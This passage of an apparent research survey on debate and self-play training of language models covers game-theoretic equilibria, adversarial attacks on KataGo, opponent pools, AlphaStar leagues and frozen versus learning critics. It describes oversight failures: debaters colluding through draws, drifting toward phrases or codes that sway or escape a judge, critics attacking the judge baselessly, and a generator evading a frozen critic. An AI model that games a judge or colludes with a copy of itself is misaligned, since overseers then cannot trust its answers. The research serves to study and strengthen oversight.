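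Under the credulous judge, the attack cuts every answer's acceptance to 0.3, so the correct answer loses its advantage. Answering correctly is still an equilibrium strategy, but so is giving the answer with flaw A half the time and the answer with flaw B the other half. Against that mix, either check would give the proposer an average reward of 0.55, compared with 0.3 under the attack, so the critic has no reason to stop attacking. The proposer's accuracy is then zero. Its exploitability is also zero, because no critic can push its reward below 0.3, the value of the game. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras require a debate protocol to produce correct answers in every equilibrium, and this game doesn't meet that requirement.

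The partly resistant judge still accepts 30% of correct answers after an attack, but only 20% of wrong ones. The critic again does best by attacking every time, and the proposer does best by answering correctly. This is the only equilibrium. The judge is much worse than before, rejecting 70% of correct answers instead of 30%, but the proposer still has an incentive to be right. Judge accuracy can therefore fall sharply during a run while proposal accuracy improves.

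The incentive is weak, however. If the reward averages eight independent votes at an acceptance rate of 0.3, its standard deviation is about 0.16, larger than the 0.1 gap between correct and wrong answers, so the proposer would need many samples to learn from it. The gap can also reverse. If the attack left acceptance rates at 0.2 for correct answers and 0.3 for wrong ones, the proposer would give only wrong answers in every equilibrium. Critics in real training runs make baseless attacks, so it matters a lot whether those attacks hurt wrong answers more than correct ones.

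### Imbalance, forgetting and cooperation

Debaters that share weights have the same general ability, but the game can still favor one role. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs without word limits, the critic soon won on almost every problem. Once one side wins every vote, neither role gets a learning signal that would restore the balance, so the trainer has to change the rules.

A critic can also lose skills it no longer needs. If the proposer abandons flaw A for a long time, the critic gets no practice at catching it, and updates from other debates may erode the skill until flaw A works again. Tseng and colleagues found that this need not happen in Go. They alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. With a moderate amount of search, each defender could usually beat the attackers from all earlier rounds. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to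 the defenders' training data, which still included games from every earlier round. Many language-model training methods, including the one Liu and colleagues use, lack that protection because they learn only from fresh games. But the attackers in Go could still beat earlier defenders even though their old games had dropped out of the data, so old skills sometimes survive without practice.

Another worry is that two copies of one model might not argue hard against each other. The constant-sum reward discourages this, because every vote the critic gives up goes to the proposer. Kenton and colleagues saw this effect in their runs. Their default prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and the critic often conceded early in training but rarely by the end.

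Debaters could gain by cooperating if their rewards no longer summed to a constant. For example, if each debater received 0.6 for a draw, both would gain from agreeing to draw whenever they were otherwise equally likely to win. If they shared weights, the same model would learn both sides of the agreement. A draw worth 0.5 to each would remove the joint gain. Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in preliminary runs, which did no better than training without a critic, but tacit cooperation is only one possible explanation.

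Self-play can also change how models communicate. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) cites earlier experiments in which agents invented codes that people could not interpret, or started with ordinary language and drifted away from it. In the paper's own experiments with a negotiation game, self-play improved the models a lot when the players' interests were fully or partly aligned. When those interests were strictly opposed, as in debate, the models improved little and tended to overfit. A fixed judge should limit the drift in debate, because a debater cannot win with a code the judge does not understand. Debaters may still drift towards phrases that happen to sway that judge.

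### What self-play missed in Go

A live opponent removes only the exploits that come up in play. If two copies share a blind spot and neither ever tries the move that exposes it, neither has a reason to learn the answer. Wang and colleagues' ring-capturing adversary won all 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo played without looking ahead, even though idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium where no opponent could exploit either player. Search helped KataGo only a little, as the adversary still won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, 82% at one million and 72% at ten million. KataGo typically predicted with more than 99% confidence that it would win until shortly before it lost the stones.

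The ring trick was the second weakness that Wang and colleagues found. An earlier adversary had tricked KataGo into ending the game too soon. After they added a rule against premature passing, that adversary lost all 1,000 test games. They then repeated the attack and discovered the ring trick. With no further training, the new adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other self-play programs, so the blind spot did not come from one unlucky training run. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

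When KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training, only 0.08% of self-play games started from them. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the updated program when that program searched 4,096 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues later attacked stronger versions of KataGo that had the same defence. They also tested two other defences. One was the nine rounds of alternating attack and defence. The other was a new program that used a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, which they trained to see whether KataGo's network design caused the weakness.

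| Defence | Adversary | Positions the defender examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | New trick involving a gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
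| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack adapted to the new program | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The newly trained attacker needed less than 5% of the defender's training compute to reach an 81% win rate, but it almost stopped winning when the defender searched more. Finding attacks also took 18 times as much compute as defending against them over the nine rounds. Tseng and colleagues conclude that protecting against any fixed attack takes little compute, but that protecting against attackers that adapt is not yet possible. Having ruled out the network design as the cause, they suspect self-play itself, because an opponent with identical strength and reasoning gives the learner little reason to explore.

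For debate, these results mainly weaken the claim that self-play reaches an equilibrium. They are less relevant to proposal accuracy, because KataGo kept winning ordinary games at a superhuman level and its weakness mattered only once someone trained an opponent to find it. A debate-trained model answers alone at deployment, with no critic trying to exploit its weaknesses. The more direct danger is that the proposer gives a wrong answer without an opponent inducing it, and its copy, acting as critic, believes the answer too. In Go, the rules would still determine the winner if both players misjudged the position, but in debate only the judge could catch the shared error.

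### Competing and cooperating debaters in theory

The arguments so far assume that the debaters can discover what persuades the judge. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies this learning problem. In its model, yes-or-no questions arrive one at a time for T rounds. In each round, the proposer picks an answer, the two debaters exchange arguments, and the judge returns a verdict. The debaters know a set of possible judging rules that includes the true one, but they don't know which rule it is, and they never see the correct answers. Under each possible rule, a debater defending the correct answer has a way to win whatever the opponent says. A mistake is a round in which the proposer's answer is wrong.

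Lechner and colleagues first ask what competing debaters should minimise. Counting lost debates doesn't work for the critic in the worst case, because a proposer that always gives a correct answer with an irrefutable argument beats every critic, so by that standard all critics are equally good. They therefore excuse the critic for those rounds. Let U be the number of irrefutable rounds. The critic's regret is its losses minus U, and the proposer's regret is simply its losses. Exactly one debater loses each round and no irrefutable round contains a mistake, so

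mistakes ≤ T − U = proposer's regret + critic's regret

The proposer makes few mistakes if both regrets are small, but they can't always be small. In one of the paper's examples, the debaters face one special question whose answer they don't know and an endless supply of ordinary questions whose answer is always 0. On each ordinary question, one of two possible arguments secures the correct verdict, and the proposer can't know which. If it picks the other, the critic can turn the verdict against it, so the proposer may lose half its debates even though its answers are correct. A worst-case standard loose enough to allow for these losses also allows strategies that give wrong answers in half of all rounds. Debaters that cooperate make at most one mistake, because they can answer 0 to every ordinary question and learn the answer to the special one from a single verdict.

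Lechner and colleagues take this as a reason to explore training with cooperating debaters. But the comparison favours cooperation partly by assumption, because their cooperating debaters both want to minimise mistakes, even though the protocol never reveals those mistakes to them. Debate exists because developers cannot assume that a model has this goal, and the competitive reward is meant to produce correct answers without it. The example does show that a debater can be right and still lose because it hasn't learned which arguments the judge accepts.

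Lechner and colleagues' results on unreliable judges cover only cooperating debaters. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct label after each prediction, k wrong labels lead to about k mistakes plus a smaller term, so the error rate approaches the rate of wrong labels. Debate can be much more sensitive to wrong verdicts. For every number d, they construct a problem that cooperating debaters can learn with d mistakes if the judge is reliable, but on which k wrong verdicts force mistakes in proportion to kd. They also give a randomised strategy that makes at most 16kd mistakes on average. If d is 10, a judge that errs in 1% of rounds could leave an error rate on the order of 10%.

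These are worst-case bounds, and in the model, the debaters get one verdict per question and cannot average out the judge's errors. Kenton and colleagues' judge made frequent errors throughout training, but their proposer's accuracy still rose.

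## Training against a pool of past opponents or a league

A frozen critic never adapts to the proposer, while a live critic can forget old skills or get stuck cycling through the same strategies with the proposer. Training against copies of the debaters saved during the run is a compromise. Each copy is fixed, but the proposer can't win by exploiting the habits of only one. The results depend on which copies the trainer keeps and how often each one plays.

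### How often to refresh the opponent

The simplest version keeps a single frozen copy of the opponent and replaces it every K updates, where K is the refresh interval. In the invented game with flaws A and B, suppose the frozen critic always checks for A. The proposer can then earn 0.9 with flaw B until the next refresh. If K is long enough for the proposer to switch completely to B, training repeats the cycle in which the proposer never answers correctly. If K is short, the proposer has moved only slightly towards B when the critic is replaced, and training behaves much like live self-play. Whether K is short depends on how fast the models learn, so an interval of fifty updates is short if a model needs a thousand to change its strategy but long if it needs only twenty.

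A lag gives the learner a steadier target. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) gives this as the reason for training game-playing agents against saved copies, since a copy of the current policy changes with every update. But a lag also delays the learner's response to new behaviour. A critic that trains against an old proposer may keep checking for flaw B after the current proposer has stopped using it, which could widen the swings between strategies.

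In *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), researchers trained a language model on a repeated game between a seeker and a hider. Its opponent was a frozen copy of the model, which they replaced after each of three blocks of 75 updates. Refreshing the opponent didn't keep the roles balanced. When the final model played itself, the seeker beat the hider by 17 points over 50 rounds, up from 6.8 before training. In a separate run, the model trained for 300 updates against one frozen copy. By the end, it beat a simple rule-based opponent by about 27 points and lost to GPT-5.4 by 10 to 12, though its results rose and fell between checkpoints. The runs differed in more than the refresh interval, so they don't show which interval is best.

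### Fictitious play

The trainer can keep all old copies of the debater. In fictitious play, a method from the 1950s, each player repeatedly chooses a best response to its opponent's average strategy so far. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, note that the players' average strategies converge to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. A trainer can approximate the method by saving each new best response and drawing opponents from the saved set with equal probability.

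The table shows the proposer's expected reward against two such pools of critics in the invented game.

| | One A-checker, one B-checker | One A-checker, three B-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Wrong answer, flaw A | 0.55 | 0.725 |
| Wrong answer, flaw B | 0.55 | 0.375 |

Against the balanced pool, the proposer does best by answering correctly, even though training against either critic alone would have taught it to give wrong answers. With two more B-checkers in the pool, the best response is an answer with flaw A, and a proposer that always gives such answers has an exploitability of 0.5 again. Adding opponents made the training worse, even though the larger pool still contains both original critics, because equal sampling gives the most weight to the skill that appears in the most snapshots.

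Fictitious play can produce this lopsided pool even if the trainer makes no mistakes. Suppose the first critic checks for A, and the proposer and critic then take turns responding to each other's full history.

| Step | Critics so far | Proposer's best response | Critic's best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Flaw B | Check for B |
| 2 | A, B | Correct answer | Check for B |
| 3 | A, B, B | Correct answer | Check for B |
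| 4 | A, B, B, B | Flaw A | Either check |

The critic keeps checking for B because flaw B is the only error in the proposer's history. By step 4, B-checkers make up so much of the pool that the proposer does better with flaw A than with the correct answer. If the critic then adds an A-checker, the correct answer becomes the best response again. As the history grows, such lapses make up a smaller share of it, so the average converges.

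The guarantee applies to the average policy, not the latest one. After step 4, the newest proposer gives only wrong answers, while the average of all four is right half the time. In poker, a player needs the average because good play involves mixing strategies. In this debate game, the critic has to keep mixing its checks, but the proposer's equilibrium strategy is to answer correctly, so a developer could deploy a single late snapshot of the proposer after checking that it isn't one that gives wrong answers.

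Heinrich and Silver's neural fictitious self-play gives each agent two networks instead of storing every past policy. One uses reinforcement learning to find a best response to the opponents' past behaviour. The other imitates the agent's own past best responses, so it approximates their average. The agents mostly play this average policy. They play the best response in a small share of games (10% in the main experiments on Leduc poker, a simplified game with six cards), and the second network learns from their moves in those games.

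In Leduc poker the method came close to an equilibrium, with an exploitability of 0.06. A standard reinforcement learning method stayed highly exploitable, and its average play didn't approach an equilibrium either. Heinrich and Silver had the agents store a random sample of their own play, in which moves from every stage of training were equally likely to survive. When the agents kept only their most recent moves, training diverged. Heinrich and Silver suspect that methods with a small, regularly replaced set of past strategies could also have problems. When a debate pool is full, deleting a random snapshot is therefore probably better than always deleting the oldest.

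### Policy-space response oracles

A trainer can also calculate how often each opponent should play. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, call their method for this policy-space response oracles. Applied to debate, it would work as follows:

1. Run debates between every saved proposer and every saved critic, and record the average rewards in a payoff table.
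2. Use the table to compute a meta-strategy for each side, which is a probability for each of its saved policies.
3. Train a new proposer against critics drawn from the critics' meta-strategy, and a new critic against proposers drawn from the proposers'.
4. Add both to the pool, fill in the missing entries in the table and repeat.

During step 3 the opponents are fixed, so any reinforcement learning method can find the best response. The procedure becomes a different method depending on how the meta-strategy is computed. If all the weight goes on the newest saved opponent, the result is repeated best response, which is like training against a single copy that is refreshed very rarely. Equal weights give fictitious play. If the meta-strategy is an equilibrium of the payoff table, the procedure is the older double oracle algorithm.

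Suppose double oracle starts the invented game with a flaw-A proposer and a critic that checks for A. The best response to that critic is flaw B, so the procedure adds a proposer that uses it, then a critic that checks for B. At the equilibrium of the resulting table, each side uses its two policies equally often. Against that mixture of critics, the correct answer scores 0.7 and either flaw scores 0.55, so the next proposer answers correctly. After that, neither side can improve.

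This approach handles the lopsided pool better than equal sampling. Once the table includes a correct proposer and one proposer for each flaw, any equilibrium gives the A-checker between 2/7 and 5/7 of the debates, however many copies of the B-checker the pool holds. But Lanctot and colleagues point out that a policy trained only against an equilibrium mixture may do badly against opponents the mixture leaves out. They therefore guarantee every saved policy a minimum share of the games.

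Their experiments show how much a policy can depend on its training partner. They repeated the same training run several times and then paired agents from different runs. In a laser-tag game, agents that had simply trained together lost 34%, 63% and 72% of their average reward on three maps when paired with agents from other runs. A parallel version of policy-space response oracles cut those losses to 6%, 8% and 15%. On the hardest map, five levels of saved policies worked nearly as well as ten. In an apple-collecting game, agents lost almost no reward when they changed partners, so the problem depends on how much the players have to react to each other.

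Lanctot and colleagues also compared their methods with Heinrich and Silver's neural fictitious self-play in Leduc poker. Their methods improved faster at first and won more against fixed opponents, but neural fictitious self-play ended with lower exploitability. Low exploitability matters more for a debate proposer, because a high score against weak critics is of little use.

### Sampling opponents in practice

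Large self-play projects have mostly used simpler rules for choosing opponents. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues trained simulated robots to compete in games such as sumo wrestling. When the robots trained only against the latest version of their opponent, one often pulled ahead early and the other could not recover. Training against randomly chosen older versions was more stable.

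Bansal and colleagues then varied how far back in training the opponents could come from. They trained four sumo agents of each body type and matched them against one another. The table gives each agent's average win rate against the other three. The rates in each column average less than 50% because some games end in a draw.

| Opponents during training | Two-legged humanoid | Four-legged "ant" |
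|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 34% |
| Most recent 20% of versions | 40% | 36% |
| Most recent half | 63% | 36% |
| All versions | 35% | 50% |

Training against the latest version of the opponent worked worst for both the humanoid and the ant, but the best range of past versions to train against differed between them. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this is because an untrained humanoid falls over at once, so its opponent learns nothing, whereas an untrained ant is still hard to push out of a small ring. A language model can already write a plausible critique before debate training starts, so its early snapshots may stay useful for longer, as the ant's did.

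Old versions of one agent can all lack the same skill. Gleave and colleagues attacked humanoids that Bansal and colleagues had trained against random past opponents, and the humanoids collapsed when a blocker lay down in front of them. Presumably no past version had won that way. Bansal and colleagues saw a milder form of the problem, in which agents that trained for a very long time did poorly against agents from other runs. Training three policies together, each playing against past and present versions of all three, produced a much stronger humanoid wrestler but made little difference for the ant.

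Training against a pool can also waste effort. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), an agent for the card game Big 2 that trained against its current self won 43.5% of its games against the strongest test opponent, while an agent that trained against earlier checkpoints won 40.6%. The paper attributes the gap to time spent correcting mistakes the learner no longer faced, but says a pool might help in a longer run.

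OpenAI used a mixture for OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), it played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past versions. The purpose was to prevent "strategy collapse", in which an agent learns only the narrow skills needed to beat its immediate predecessor. Every ten iterations, OpenAI added the current agent to the pool. Each past opponent i had a quality score qᵢ, and its chance pᵢ of being drawn was proportional to e raised to the power qᵢ. When the current agent beat opponent i, the score changed to

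qᵢ − 0.01 / (N × pᵢ)

where N is the number of past opponents. Nothing changed when the past opponent won. Opponents that kept losing therefore dropped out of use, and dividing by pᵢ compensated for how rarely some of them played.

OpenAI doesn't report results for other ratios, so the 80/20 split is more a precedent than a finding. The system won 99.4% of 7,257 games when OpenAI opened it to the public for four days, but 29 teams found ways to beat it.

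### Why some games need a varied population

In some games, skill is mostly transitive, meaning that if X beats Y and Y beats Z, then X usually beats Z. The current opponent is then a good training partner, because an agent that beats it can usually beat its predecessors too. Rock-paper-scissors is completely non-transitive. Lanctot and colleagues use it to illustrate the worst case for double oracle, which has to find all three moves before its pool contains an equilibrium. A game with a hundred moves in a similar loop would need far more opponents.

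The invented debate game also contains a loop, because each flaw beats one kind of check and loses to the other. Giving the correct answer breaks the loop, but only if the pool covers both flaws. If there are more kinds of flaw, the pool needs more specialists or critics with broader skills. With these payoffs, adding specialists works for at most three kinds of flaw, the same limit as for a single critic that varies its checks.

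It is unclear how much this matters in real debates. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycling in their run, which suggests a pool might have added little there. When the proposer cannot answer a question, a pool could stop it from switching back and forth between flaws but couldn't give it the answer.

### AlphaStar's league

In the strategy video game StarCraft II, many strategies beat one another in loops. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) cites work by Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) on how self-play can cycle through such strategies indefinitely. The paper's program, AlphaStar, trained in a league, a pool that also includes agents trained to find weaknesses in others.

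The main agents were the ones Vinyals and colleagues wanted to make strong. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past players from the whole league. The remaining 15% were against past main agents they could no longer beat and past main exploiters, or were more self-play if there were no such opponents. The main exploiters trained to beat the main agents. When an exploiter won more than 70% of its games or reached a time limit, Vinyals and colleagues saved a copy and reset the exploiter to its starting weights to encourage a new strategy. The league exploiters trained to find strategies that beat the league as a whole, and were reset a quarter of the time. DeepMind (2019) compared exploiters to a player's friends who practise a particular strategy to expose the player's flaws, without trying to beat everyone.

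When a learner drew from past players, it didn't choose them equally often. If w(B) is the learner's win rate against opponent B, then

chance of drawing B = f(w(B)) / the sum of f(w(C)) over every opponent C in the pool

The usual choice of f was (1 − w)ⁿ, with n above zero. This never selects an opponent that the learner always beats, and a larger n concentrates play on the hardest opponents. For struggling learners, Vinyals and colleagues instead used w(1 − w), which favours opponents of similar strength to the learner.

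In the lopsided pool of one A-checker and three B-checkers, a proposer that always uses flaw A scores 0.2 against the A-checker and 0.9 against each of the others. With expected reward in place of win rate and n set to 1, this rule then draws the A-checker in 73% of debates instead of 25%, which cuts the average reward for flaw A to 0.39. But if the proposer goes back to answering correctly every time, all four critics are equally hard, the A-checker's share returns to 25%, and flaw A again earns a higher reward than a correct answer. A proposer that learns gradually would be at a balance point when it used flaw A about 8% of the time, or about 4% with n set to 2. The rule therefore reduces the damage from a badly composed pool but does not remove it.

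Vinyals and colleagues compared rules for choosing opponents in a smaller version of their setup with only main agents. Elo measures playing strength, and the last column gives the learner's win rate against the past version it beat least often, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions, drawn equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, harder ones more often | 1,273 | 70% |
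| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current, half harder past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Pure self-play produced agents almost as strong as the mixture did, but they lost the ability to beat some of their earlier versions. Training only on past versions prevented this but produced much weaker agents. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' Elo from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. The same additions raised the score for how well the whole league held up against rival leagues from 6% to 35% and then to 62%.

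Human games had an even larger effect. An agent trained without them reached an Elo of only 149, compared with 1,540 for an agent trained with all the techniques that drew on human play. Exploration alone would almost never have discovered the long sequences of moves that make up a strategy. Language models start with something similar to these human games, because their pretraining data contains many styles of argument and criticism.

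The final AlphaStar agents played people anonymously and ranked above 99.8% of active human players. Vinyals and colleagues caution that these games don't directly measure how exploitable the agents would be if people could play them repeatedly.

### Pools and leagues for language models

Little published work trains language models against pools, and no debate-training run published by October 2026 appears to have used a pool or a league. A pool would suit adversarial safety training, in which an attacker tries to provoke harmful output from a defender, but *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) generates both sides from the current policy. Its pseudocode labels this policy "frozen" because the weights stay fixed while the model produces a batch, but the opponent changes at every training step, so this is live self-play. *Policy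 Space Response Oracles* (2024), a survey, cites a game-theoretic framework for such attacks on language models. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses language models to write new policies as computer code rather than training them as debaters.

In debate, a critic that beats the proposer may only have found a weakness in the judge, whereas an exploiter that beats AlphaStar at StarCraft has found a real weakness in its play. Under the credulous judge from the earlier example, a live critic that always attacks gives the proposer no incentive to be right. Suppose 20% of the debates instead use old critics that check honestly, half of them for one flaw and half for the other. In those debates, a correct answer earns 0.15 more than a wrong one on average, so across all debates it earns 0.03 more, which is a weak incentive.

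AlphaStar's sampling rule would work against this benefit. A proposer that always answers correctly scores 0.3 against critics that attack and 0.7 against honest ones, so with equal numbers of each and n set to 1, the rule would match it with attackers 70% of the time. Exploiter critics would probably also learn to attack the judge. A debate league would need to screen its critics, for example by testing on problems with known answers whether each critic gets more wrong answers rejected than correct ones.

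A pool of past opponents is easy to store. A model with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so 50 snapshots need about 800 gigabytes of disk space. To generate critiques, the trainer has to load one extra set of weights at a time. *Beyond Successful Play* kept its frozen opponents as adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a shared model. Adapters reduce both the disk space needed and the amount of data to load.

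Kenton and colleagues' procedure trains on only one turn from each debate, so an opponent drawn from a pool could take the other role without adding judge calls. But the trainer should make all the alternative versions of a turn face the same pool member, because otherwise a solution could score well merely by facing a weak critic.

A full payoff table requires many more judge calls. With 20 proposers, 20 critics, 200 problems per pairing and eight verdicts per debate, it takes 640,000 calls, and adding one new proposer and one new critic takes another 65,600. Even then, each entry's standard error could be as high as 0.035, more than the 0.025 advantage that flaw A had in the lopsided pool. AlphaStar's rule uses only the learner's own win rates, which a trainer can estimate largely from debates that training already produces.

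Most of the compute in a league goes to training the exploiters. AlphaStar had three main agents and nine exploiters, each trained on 32 specialised processors for 44 days. A debate league with the same proportions would need about four times as much compute as training the main model alone, including compute for judge calls. Exploiters might need less than that, since the adversary that beat KataGo used under 14% of KataGo's training compute. However, using less compute is risky. *TStarBot-X* (2020) copied AlphaStar's league with one main agent and four exploiters, consuming game data at about a thirtieth of AlphaStar's speed. The agents kept improving, but after five days the league still contained little variety. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* tries to make exploiters better at finding weaknesses by giving them specific goals.

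Including opponents that don't need training during the run adds variety with less compute. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 75% of a racing agent's opponents came from about 55 of its own snapshots and the rest from 20 fixed policies. Four of the fixed policies had learned only to drive fast laps and ignored other racers, and the other 16 came from separate training runs. A debate trainer could similarly combine past critics with critics built by prompting other models to check for different kinds of error.

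## Fixed and co-trained opponents compared in other language-model training

Outside debate, several teams have compared training a language model with a fixed partner to training it with one that keeps learning. In most of these comparisons, the reward comes from the rules of a game, an automatic checker or a simulated environment, so neither model can gain by persuading a judge of something false. The results show what a learning partner adds when judge hacking is mostly impossible.

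### Self-play in text games

Liu and colleagues ran their comparison on Kuhn poker, a three-card betting game in which each player sees only their own card. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, for 400 steps against one of four opponents: the current version of itself, a program that made random legal moves, Mistral-Small-3 or Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. The reward depended only on the result of the game. They then tested the models on mathematics and general reasoning problems that were not used in training.

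| Training step | Gemini-trained model's win rate against Gemini | Self-play model's win rate against itself 16 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

The self-play model scored about 40% on mathematics and 45% on general reasoning. The model trained against Gemini, the best of the fixed opponents, scored about 5 points lower on mathematics and 3 points lower on general reasoning. Training against the random program failed completely. That program never made an invalid move, so the learner had to produce valid moves for a whole game before it could win. Mistral and Gemini sometimes made invalid moves, which gave the learner some early wins.

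Liu and colleagues conclude that models trained against a fixed opponent exploit static strategies, meaning that they learn replies to one opponent's habits, which are of little use elsewhere. Their evidence is indirect, because a win rate of 62.5% against Gemini could also come from playing poker well. A more direct test would compare each model's play with the equilibrium of Kuhn poker, which is known exactly. The lower reasoning scores could also be due to the slow start against Gemini, which self-play avoids. The steady 50–52% win rate in self-play isn't evidence of progress, because a model that learned nothing would also win about half its games against its recent self.

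Two related experiments also favoured co-training. *MARSHAL* (2025) compared self-play with training against fixed expert opponents in strategy games and found that the fixed opponents led to overfitting. One agent trained this way kept a positive score in Kuhn poker but scored zero in the other five games. In *Search Self-play* (2025), one model writes questions that require searching for information and another answers them. Training both models gave the best average score. When only the answering model learned, its reward soon levelled off near 0.9. This plateau looks like the loss of training signal that any fixed opponent eventually causes, which can happen even if the learner hasn't found an exploit.

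### A validator that checks the critic

The game in *RLAC*, by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), is closer to debate. A generator writes a biography or a computer program, and a critic names one thing that is probably wrong with it, such as a false fact or an input on which the program fails. An external validator then checks the claim. The critic receives 1 if the error is real, the generator receives 1 if it is not, and the other model receives 0. The two models start from the same weights but train separately.

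Let R(s, a, c) be 1 if output a passes check c for instruction s, and 0 if it fails. Wu and colleagues count an output as correct only if it passes every check, which is the same as requiring

the minimum of R(s, a, c) over every check c = 1

There are usually too many checks to run them all, so the critic looks for one that fails. The generator learns to raise the average of R while the critic learns to lower it. Debate's guarantees rely on the same "for every" requirement, with a judge in place of the validator, and freezing the critic weakens it just as freezing the opponent does in debate.

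Wu and colleagues tested this by repeating the training with a frozen critic. They also ran a version in which the critic learned but the validator's verdicts were random. The table shows the average number of facts in eight-sentence biographies that Qwen3-4B wrote about 50 people who were not in the training set.

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
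| Frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
| Learning critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |
| Learning critic, random verdicts | 19.84 | 12.83 | 0.607 |

The generator trained against the frozen critic scored slightly higher on the paper's main measure, the share of facts that were correct. Wu and colleagues call this result superficial because the generator achieved it by writing fewer facts. With the learning critic, the generator included almost four more correct facts per biography and one more incorrect fact. Which result is better depends on how much a reader minds errors compared with omissions. The reward doesn't discourage omissions, since either critic can object only to what the generator has written.

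The validator's rulings are stronger evidence that the frozen critic stopped being useful. During training, the share of its accusations that the validator rejected quickly rose to about 81%. About 82% of the facts in the finished biographies were correct, so a critic that picked facts at random would have done about as well. The learning critic was still right in about 40% of its accusations by round 16, roughly twice the rate expected from random picking. This comparison is approximate because the accusations come from training and the fact counts from the test biographies.

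The results for programming were similar but less conclusive. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and measured the share of the critic's test cases that exposed real bugs. This share fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds with the frozen critic but stayed above 39% with the learning critic. Wu and colleagues attribute the fall to evasion, because the frozen critic's tests had become minor variations on earlier ones and the generator was simplifying its programs without fixing the bugs. A falling share could also mean that fewer bugs were left to find.

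On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the model solved 91.5% before this training, 92.1% after training with the frozen critic and 93.3% after training with the learning critic. The difference between the two critics is two problems, which could easily be chance.

In a run with the larger Qwen3-8B, training the critic at first lowered the share of correct facts from 0.653 to 0.641, because the critic's early objections were often trivial or wrong. The share then rose to 0.889 as the critic improved.

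Experiments with frozen scorers, which give a number instead of an argument, have had mixed results. In *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026), a frozen scorer's ratings kept rising while the true success rate fell from 78% to zero. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a frozen scorer ranked right answers above wrong ones equally well throughout 310 training steps.

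### Advisers that stop learning

In other experiments, the second model helps the first. Their authors call this model a critic, but "adviser" is clearer here because it doesn't argue against anyone. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, trained agents with a system called ECHO. The agent first attempts a task and receives a score s₀ between 0 and 1. The adviser reads the attempt and the score and writes eight separate diagnoses of what went wrong. The agent then tries again once with each diagnosis, and each new attempt gets a score s₁. The agent learns from these scores, and the adviser's reward for each diagnosis is

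ln((1.1 − s₀) / (1.1 − s₁))

This formula gives more weight to improvements near the maximum score. Raising a score from 0.1 to 0.15 earns the adviser about 0.05, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 earns about 0.29.

Li and colleagues used four simulated environments. The agents shopped online in WebShop, did household tasks in ALFWorld, ran science experiments in SciWorld and searched for answers to questions in DeepSearch. The environments' own scoring rules set the reward. Li and colleagues then froze the adviser and repeated the training with everything else unchanged.

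| Model and environment | No adviser | Frozen adviser | Learning adviser | Drop from freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, WebShop | 82.37 | 83.60 | 90.03 | 6.43 |
| Qwen3-4B, ALFWorld | 87.50 | 85.75 | 91.25 | 5.50 |
| Qwen3-4B, SciWorld | 79.14 | 68.58 | 82.88 | 14.30 |
| Qwen3-4B, DeepSearch | 33.25 | 40.25 | 47.25 | 7.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WebShop | 83.55 | 84.99 | 89.97 | 4.98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ALFWorld | 89.50 | 92.50 | 93.75 | 1.25 |
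| Qwen2.5-7B, SciWorld | 81.24 | 72.19 | 85.63 | 13.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSearch | 42.25 | 42.50 | 46.75 | 4.25 |

Freezing the adviser lowered the score in every case. In SciWorld, both models did much worse with a frozen adviser than with none. Li and colleagues suspect that the agents followed advice that no longer matched the mistakes they were making.

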